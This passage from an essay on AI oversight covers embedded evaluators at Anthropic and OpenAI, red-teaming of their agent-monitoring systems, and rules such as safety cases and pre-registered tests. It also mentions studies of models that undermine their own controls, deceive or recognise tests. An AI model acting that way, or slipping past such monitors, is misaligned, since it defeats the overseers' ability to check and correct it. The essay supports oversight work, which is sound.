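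Two sets of experts also cost more than one. Drug approvals offer a way to judge whether the second set is worth having, since companies often apply to both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Paquet summarizes a comparison of more than a hundred applications from 2014 to 2016, in which the two agencies agreed 91% of the time at first and 98% after companies resubmitted applications or asked for reconsideration. According to the EMA, some differences arose because it often received applications later and saw more trials or longer-term results.

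A second review can be worthwhile even if it usually agrees with the first. Suppose a staff reviews 100 AI models and disagrees with the developer about nine. Three of the nine are unsafe, and stopping each one saves the safety officer a loss of 9. The other six are safe, and she forgoes a gain of 1 by stopping each one. The staff leaves her better off by 27 − 6 = 21, so it is worth having if each of the 100 reviews costs less than 0.21. A developer that expects a second review may also drop its weakest proposals, which raises the rate of agreement and makes the staff look less useful than it is.

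Congress's decision to close its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 is a reminder that such staffs are politically exposed.

### Which features mattered

| Staff | Data | Time | Reports to | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems Analysis | Mostly the services' figures | Annual budget cycle | Secretary of defense | Rarely |
| CBO | Departments' data | Set by Congress's timetable | Congress | Yes |
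| FDA reviewers | Results for each patient | Usually 6 or 10 months | FDA officials | Many reviews, after approval |
| NASA's centre | Test data and its own tests | About 11 weeks for Starliner | Chief engineer | Many reports |

The value of raw data is clearest in medicine, because the FDA and journals both have experts check trials, but journals seldom give theirs the results for each patient. RAPS reported on researchers who described a pattern of trials that met their main goals but were later found to have serious risks or flaws when the FDA analyzed the data. They concluded that ordinary peer review is not strict enough to check complex trial data. A safety officer whose analysts saw only the development team's summary would be in much the same position as a journal's reviewers.

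In the Starliner case, engineers had time to run their tests because the astronauts could stay on the station. CBO had the expertise to assess the 2017 health bill, but the House voted before CBO reported. An analytic staff therefore needs either an early start or a rule that no decision is made until it reports.

An overseer's experts need to know the particular system they oversee. Aerospace America reported that a later investigation of Starliner blamed NASA's "limited touch" supervision of Boeing for leaving the agency without the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently. Although NASA had some of the world's best spacecraft engineers, it needed weeks of tests to understand thrusters it had already cleared for a flight with astronauts.

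A direct line to the decision-maker prevents the kind of filtering that kept Columbia's engineers from explaining themselves to Ham. The decision-maker can still disagree, as Marks did when he approved Elevidys, but it is harder for him to claim afterwards that he did not know.

A staff that is free to publish can influence people other than its overseer. In Beetsma and Debrun's model, a fiscal council with no power over the budget can still improve policy by helping voters recognise incompetent politicians. Beetsma, Busse and colleagues (*Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?*, 2022) found that budgets tended to turn out better than governments had projected where a council produced or assessed the economic forecast and received a lot of media attention. They would prefer councils to write the forecast themselves. Rejecting a budget is a serious step, so a council that can only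 endorse or reject the government's forecast will hesitate to reject it, and a government that knows this can make its forecast a little too optimistic.

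## Can outside assessors inside AI companies fill the gap?

A board without its own analysts might rely on embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems or staff. Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting them in the autumn of 2026. Unlike CBO, these assessors have no legal right to data, so they see only what the company agrees to show them.

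Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models work against their developers' intentions, argued for such access that September in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argued that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, as in the Hugging Face attack, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. It wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

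Outside evaluators also needed permission to publish. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), they signed confidentiality agreements and submitted their work to the company for written approval. OpenAI said it checked for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it let METR and Apollo publish reports on its models. But a company with the right to approve publication can keep an unwelcome finding from the public even if it gives the evaluator full access.

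### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate how its agents had behaved. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, the three researchers first had two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days, or at most 18 working days between the three of them.

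They could not read all the material in that time. In their August report, they acknowledged that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents". They considered the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than those of human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often lacked key details.

Suppose a researcher can read 200 transcripts carefully in a day. Three researchers could read 3,600 in six days, less than 4% of a collection of 100,000. For the rest, they would have to take a sample or trust a summary, much like a board that reads management's summary. The investigators at least told their readers about this weakness. An assessor with full access but little time can easily miss what a slower reading would have found.

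### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

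Reuters reported that six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the assessors as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

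Anthropic worries that model designs could leak, since the evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic, the company generally tries to share a design, after internal approval, if the question is important enough. METR also keeps the team's work from its other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. Hackers can also target an evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

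Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. These terms may partly result from hard bargaining. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

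Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the third of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

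### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares two of these with METR's agreement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | From October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
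| Assessors | Six | Six | Individuals approved by OpenAI |
| Systems | About the same as internal risk teams, without model architecture | Code, data and models relevant to four agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Talking to staff | Staff encouraged to share information | Staff approved by OpenAI | No interviews in the published terms |
| Publication | No company veto over findings | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
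| Redactions | Narrow categories, open to public challenge | Confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. Six people working for four months would have about 500 working days between them, compared with the 18 that the August investigators had on site.

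OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it could make the company look bad. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo may suggest some.

Apollo also needs a formal confirmation from OpenAI, called an attestation, before it can publish something it learned in conversation with employees, unless it can establish the point independently (terms quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds a record in the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and it may tell readers if OpenAI declines. The rule keeps rumours out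 of the report, but it helps least with failures that left no trace.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the quality of tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see at least one model that only OpenAI's employees use, including the model's raw chain of thought. Outsiders could previously see a test's results, but Transluce can check whether the test itself was good. This could reveal when a development team has chosen a weak test, although OpenAI selects which tests Transluce reviews.

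METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for its outputs. The search will include failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities but is limited to that run and the agreed access. Mother Jones noticed a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

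Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they process information. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are meant primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weak check on what OpenAI tells its overseers.

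### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. The November agreements fall short of that, and Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the most specific criticisms in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been its technical contact for the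 August investigation. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Its spokesperson added that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the claims they were assessing.

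Narrow scopes have some advantages. A team with six weeks may learn more from a few tests than from searching an entire company's files, as the August investigators' struggle with the volume of material suggests. Limiting interviews to an approved list is harder to defend. An investigator at NASA in 1985 who could speak only to people chosen by the booster managers might never have met Roger Boisjoly, and would probably not have known to ask for him. Internal messages also matter because they can reveal who disagreed with a decision.

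OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. This removes some of the protection that a silent firm has in Dye's model. Suppose 5% of the records an assessor requests would reveal a problem, and the company refuses 60% of those requests. If it also refuses 10% of requests for harmless records, to protect secrets, then 24% of the refused records would reveal a problem. If it refuses 30% of the harmless requests, the share is just under 10%. A company with broad grounds for refusal can therefore hide bad news more easily, even if it must disclose every refusal.

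### Reviewing a risk report and making an assessment

An assessor can check the developer's own argument or build a separate one. METR checked the developer's argument in 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. It tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on evidence that the public could not see.

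METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but warned that its own methods would not have withstood a developer who tried to game the review. It also saw an important role for outsiders who make their own assessments, since they might consider dangers the developer did not have in mind. A reviewer who only reads the developer's report may notice that the evidence does not support the conclusion, but will not find problems outside the report's scope without examining the system directly.

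A review can still be useful to a sceptical overseer. METR (2026) concluded in May that a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

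An overseer can learn that an argument is weak without learning how dangerous the model is. If a reviewer persuades the safety officer that the developer's report proves nothing, the officer returns to her earlier estimate of 72% and still needs new evidence.

METR has also gathered evidence itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR then wrote its own assessment and sent each company a private report. It needed the companies' approval to publish non-public facts.

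In the spring, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In the autumn, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reported that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who had only checked the companies' descriptions of their monitoring would probably have missed them.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

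A pollution experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, suggests how much an auditor's findings can depend on who hires him. Plants there had to submit environmental audits to the state regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

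In that half, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reductions.

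Because Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues introduced the changes together, we cannot tell from the experiment whether random assignment would have worked without the repeated measurements. This matters for AI because an assessor's judgement of how likely a model is to cause a disaster is much harder to check. Nobody can repeat it as a measurement, the way a second technician can measure the smoke from the same chimney.

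OpenAI said in 2025 that it never made payment depend on an assessor's results. That may not be enough. Under the old system in Gujarat, a plant that disliked an honest auditor could hire a different one the next year. Some of the new AI arrangements go further. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not have to depend on fees from a developer.

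Another of Anthropic's evaluators is Faculty, an AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which has closer ties to Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could lose much more than its evaluation fee if it writes a critical report.

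The AI companies also still choose their assessors. Even an organisation that refuses their money may want to be invited back, because it cannot study an unreleased model anywhere else. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details, which gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Transluce would also lose credibility, however, if it published a report that later incidents contradicted. An independent body could remove much of this pressure by assigning assessors itself, as the researchers in Gujarat did, though only a few organisations have the skills for the work.

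### Lessons from resident bank examiners

According to Clubic, Anthropic compared its new arrangement to bank supervision but admitted that the parallel was imperfect. Regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had such teams in the biggest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Afterwards, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew largely on interviews with New York Fed staff.

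Beim concluded that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so looked for problems less aggressively and followed them up less forcefully. One interviewee had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting work. The New York Fed's habits made this worse. Its staff looked for consensus and were reluctant to speak up, so a worried examiner could find it hard to get a blunt warning past his superiors.

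The banks had not chosen these examiners and could not lawfully refuse them documents, so the reforms that worked in Gujarat would not have been enough. People who work alongside a bank's managers may come to see its risks as the managers do. Vaughan described a similar process among the engineers who came to accept damaged O-rings. An AI assessor who admires the researchers they work beside, or hopes to join them, could be just as susceptible to adopting their view of the risks.

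Interviews after a crisis are limited evidence. Staff may have exaggerated how clearly they saw the problem at the time, and Beim had no comparable group of examiners who worked outside the banks. An examiner who visited twice a year might have deferred less to the bank but also understood it less well.

Shorter stays and rotating teams could reduce deference, but assessors would have less experience. In six weeks, Transluce's staff will have little time to become attached to OpenAI or to learn how its tests work. OpenAI's protocols for assessors include conflict disclosures, as well as cooling-off periods that make it harder for an assessor to go straight from judging a company to working for it.

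### Who hears the findings?

METR's reports on Anthropic are public, while Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. A director can read a public report, but it may be redacted or come out after she has had to decide.

METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 report on 8 May. Its reviews of two sections of the August report followed on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR. The criticism could influence decisions about later models, and it gave Anthropic a reason to make its next report more rigorous. But both reviews came too late to inform a release decision in August. The METR team now working at Anthropic should be able to react faster if someone who can block a release asks for its view beforehand.

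Transluce's agreement is clearer about how the board will be informed. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions directly to the committee if other routes fail. The committee's version could contain much more than the published one, because Transluce may not publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, including the models whose release a board could still prevent.

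The committee's members would still need to understand the report. If Transluce found that a test for deception missed a third of the cases planted in it, a director would want to know whether that was unusual and which release decisions had relied on the test. She could ask OpenAI's management, but management would be explaining the faults in its own tests. She could get more independent answers by inviting Transluce's staff to a meeting without management.

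An overseer may also want to choose the question. Apollo's four claims and Transluce's review of selected tests came from negotiations with OpenAI's management. A director might be more worried about a test that neither side thought to include. If it asked early enough, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could use its right to request an outside review to have its own question answered.

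## Which decision rules reduce dependence on the informed side?

Outside assessors tell a board more, but they may report too late or investigate the wrong question. A company can also change the rules for what its development team must do before anyone approves a release. Such rules can help an overseer even if she never gets better at judging AI models.

### Refusal as the default

The safety officer normally requires a 90% chance that a model is safe. Just before a deadline, she approved one with a 72% chance because refusing would have lowered her payoff by 2. Suppose a company rule forbids any release until the team supplies evidence that meets the 90% standard. The team can then no longer use the deadline to get a release without evidence, so it has to run the test that catches 80% of unsafe models. Out of 1,000 models, 776 pass and 224 fail. Counting the loss of 2 for each failure,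 her average payoff is about −0.23, compared with −1.8 if she approves everything.

A safety case puts the same burden on whoever proposes to operate a system. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that British operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation. Britain also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator, so it is hard to tell how much the safety cases themselves achieved. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers could use safety cases too, but that more was needed before they could substantially inform decisions.

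On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, as described in Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, any one reviewer can veto a training run. The reviewers include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of spotting a hidden flaw, at least one would spot it 66% of the time. But they all read the same document, so they may all miss the same flaw. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected training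 if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

OpenAI had already reversed the burden of proof for security alerts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The extra monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by an estimated 20%, and the stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases and its other new requirements were slowing releases.

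A company that takes on these burdens alone may fall behind its rivals. OpenAI therefore proposed that all developers prove their safeguards work before exceeding agreed limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. The proposal did not specify the first limit or how a developer would pass the check.

A safety case can become a formality if everyone already believes the system is safe. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified without making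 this clear to its customer. An overseer who cannot judge a long technical argument may approve it as uncritically as she would a short summary.

A rule's scope also matters. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. A safety officer therefore could not rely on them to stop a release.

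### Tests fixed in advance

Suppose each run of the officer's test independently catches 80% of unsafe models. If the team runs it five times and reports only a passing run, an unsafe model passes at least once 67% of the time. A model with a reported pass then has a 79% chance of being safe, although the officer thinks the chance is 93%. If the company fixes the number of runs beforehand and requires the team to report them all, she can trust the 93%.

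Medicine offers some evidence for such rules. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large American trials related to heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. Around 2000, researchers began to register that measure publicly before starting a trial, and only 2 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit. Registration may have stopped researchers from choosing the most flattering measure afterwards, but existing care may also have improved, making it harder for new treatments to do better.

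Registration does little unless someone compares the plan with the report. In *COMPare*, Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 of them. Researchers reported an average of about five measures per trial that they had not planned and did not declare as additions. All five journals had endorsed guidelines against this practice.

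In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that AI companies specify their risk thresholds in advance, and the protections each would trigger. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, went further in a proposal for a hypothetical US government project. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. They would have to report an ability well before it was dangerous enough to require a pause, so that the leaders had time to respond.

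Full reporting also requires records that nobody can secretly edit. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage for transcripts of what its agents do. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds that block further work.

Fixed tests can become outdated, which is why Anthropic stopped specifying its own in advance. A company could let the team add or replace tests as long as it still reports the original ones and explains each change. A larger weakness is that a team that writes its own list could choose tests that favour the result it wants, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor did. Someone else should approve the list before the team knows the results.

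### A review period that starts when the evidence arrives

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave testers "just a few days" for work that used to take weeks or months, as quoted in EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*. A minimum review period would prevent such rushed testing, but only if the team under review cannot use up most of the period by sending its evidence late.

A rule in American merger law makes officials less dependent on the companies they review. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days after notifying the government. If officials ask for more information, the companies generally have to wait another 30 days after they have substantially complied, so a company that sends its documents late delays its own merger. The rule gives officials time, but the companies may merge when the period ends if the government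 does nothing.

A deadline for the overseer can increase its dependence on the informed side. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before its review deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than those it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and drugs that took until the deadline may have been harder to judge. The agency can extend its deadline by three months if a company submits a major addition to its application, so submitting evidence at the last minute is a less effective way to rush reviewers.

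A review period delays safe models as well as dangerous ones, and would delay a model that fixes a serious security flaw in its predecessor. A company would want an exception for such fixes, but a team in a hurry could then describe an ordinary release as a security fix. A team could also send thousands of pages on the first day, making it hard for the officer to find the few important ones.

### Advocates for each side

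*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an overseer might prefer two partisan investigators to one impartial one. Suppose the safety officer plans a limited trial of a model. She would release it fully if she received only evidence of large benefits, and cancel it if she received only evidence of serious danger. If she received both kinds of evidence or neither, she would keep to the trial. Searching for either kind costs an investigator 1 and succeeds half the time.

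The decision-maker can pay only according to what she decides. If one investigator earns a bonus whenever she abandons the trial, a single search gives him a 50% chance of earning it. Doing both searches and reporting everything gives him the same chance, because she keeps the trial if the two findings cancel out, so he won't do the second search. If he earns the bonus when she keeps the trial, he can get it by doing nothing. She can get both searches done by promising 4 to one advocate if she releases the model fully and 4 to another if she cancels it. When both search, each has a 25% chance of winning, so his expected payment is 1, which just covers the cost of his search.

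The drawback is that each advocate will hide evidence that helps the other side. *Partisan Advocates* extended the analysis to payments that depend on the information itself and found that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that competing senders never reveal less than they would if they colluded, provided each can produce any additional evidence that the whole group could produce. In the persuasion example, the team's test left the officer with an average payoff of 0. Suppose a critic who wants every model refused can also run any test. He could add one that makes most models look just short of 90% safe, and the team would have to respond with better evidence. In equilibrium, the officer learns which models are safe, and her average payoff rises to 0.72. A critic who can only read the team's report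 cannot add such a test. Without equal access to evidence, adding a rival can lead the senders to reveal less.

An easier method is to ask a colleague to argue against the proposal. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that this tended to produce better decisions than an expert's unchallenged recommendation. Most of the experiments used artificial business problems.

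In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared assigned critics with people who really disagreed. Groups that faced a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups that faced an assigned critic, even one who believed her own argument. Listeners may take an argument less seriously if they know someone had to make it. The two studies measured different things and are compatible, since an assigned critic can be better than none but worse than a real dissenter.

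Under OpenAI's September guidelines, once the training team completes its safety case, an assigned critic from elsewhere on the staff looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report to which the team must respond. The research suggests choosing someone who already doubts the case. The critic would also need time with the model and a manager who loses nothing if the run stops. Otherwise, the report may contain only objections that the team can easily answer.

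### Channels that bypass management

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reported that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new protections followed. The employees had warned people who were trying to meet the release date. Copying the board's safety committee would have given the directors a reason to ask about monitoring, although they might have accepted the same answer.

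Hastings-Woodhouse recommended a dissent channel that has to resolve each disagreement, not just record it. Employees who want to stay anonymous could have a surrogate speak for them. For emergencies, she pointed to CRITIC, a system that American agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the delivery time for these messages to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

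A dissenting message can reach senior officials without changing the decision. In 2016, 51 American diplomats used the State Department's dissent channel to argue for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not adopt their proposal. He had the right to reject it, and the channel had still served its purpose, which was to ensure that senior officials saw the proposal.

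Internal auditors can look for problems that no employee reports. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier noted in *How to design an AI ethics board* that many company directors work part-time and rely on management for information, so they need an independent ally inside the company. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett proposed a permanent team that examines how well the company manages risk and reports directly to the board. He acknowledged that the team would cost money and slow work down, and that there was little empirical evidence for its benefits. Such auditors might notice that a team had skipped a required test, but they might not know whether the test was any good.

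An extra reviewer can also make other people less careful. Schuett and colleagues warned that teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they relied on an ethics board to do it, just as the museum's curator did less research when the director did more. A company can also ignore such a board. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced, without consulting the board, that it planned to put Taser-equipped drones in schools.

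Employees will use a reporting channel only if they expect to keep their jobs. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October may have weakened that expectation, especially since two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI now lets any employee flag a suspected incident and promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. The reports go to OpenAI's own safety and alignment teams, so the channel alone does not give the board an account from outside management.

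### A launch on Thursday

The safety officer in the opening example received a short summary on Tuesday, two days before the planned launch, and her only options were release and cancellation. The table shows how much each rule would have reduced the team's control.

| Rule | What the team tests | What it reports | Options it offers | When it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case required | Partly closed, if she notices a missing test | Partly closed, since gaps count against release | Open | Partly closed, since late evidence can delay the launch |
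| Tests fixed in advance, all results reported | Closed if someone else approves the list | Closed for the listed tests | Open | Open |
| Three-week review of the full evidence | Open | Open, unless someone checks that it is complete | Partly closed, since she has time to develop others | Closed |
| Rival advocate with access to the model | Partly closed | Partly closed | Closed if he may propose options | Open |
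| Direct channel to the board | Open, unless an employee spots the gap | Partly closed | Partly closed | Open, unless an employee warns the board early |

If the company adopted only a review period, she might spend three weeks studying a summary that omits the worst results. A fixed list of tests would give her every result, but without a review period she would receive them on Tuesday and have two days to read them. Using both rules would postpone the launch and give her the results, but she would still have to choose between release and cancellation. The company could require every proposal to include a limited trial, although a team that dislikes the idea might design a trial that nobody would choose.

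If the chief executive can waive these rules on Wednesday night, the team may prepare for a waiver instead of a review. The board should therefore have to approve any waiver in writing, after seeing the team's evidence. Otherwise the directors might never hear of the waiver, as Mulloy's superiors at NASA never heard of his.
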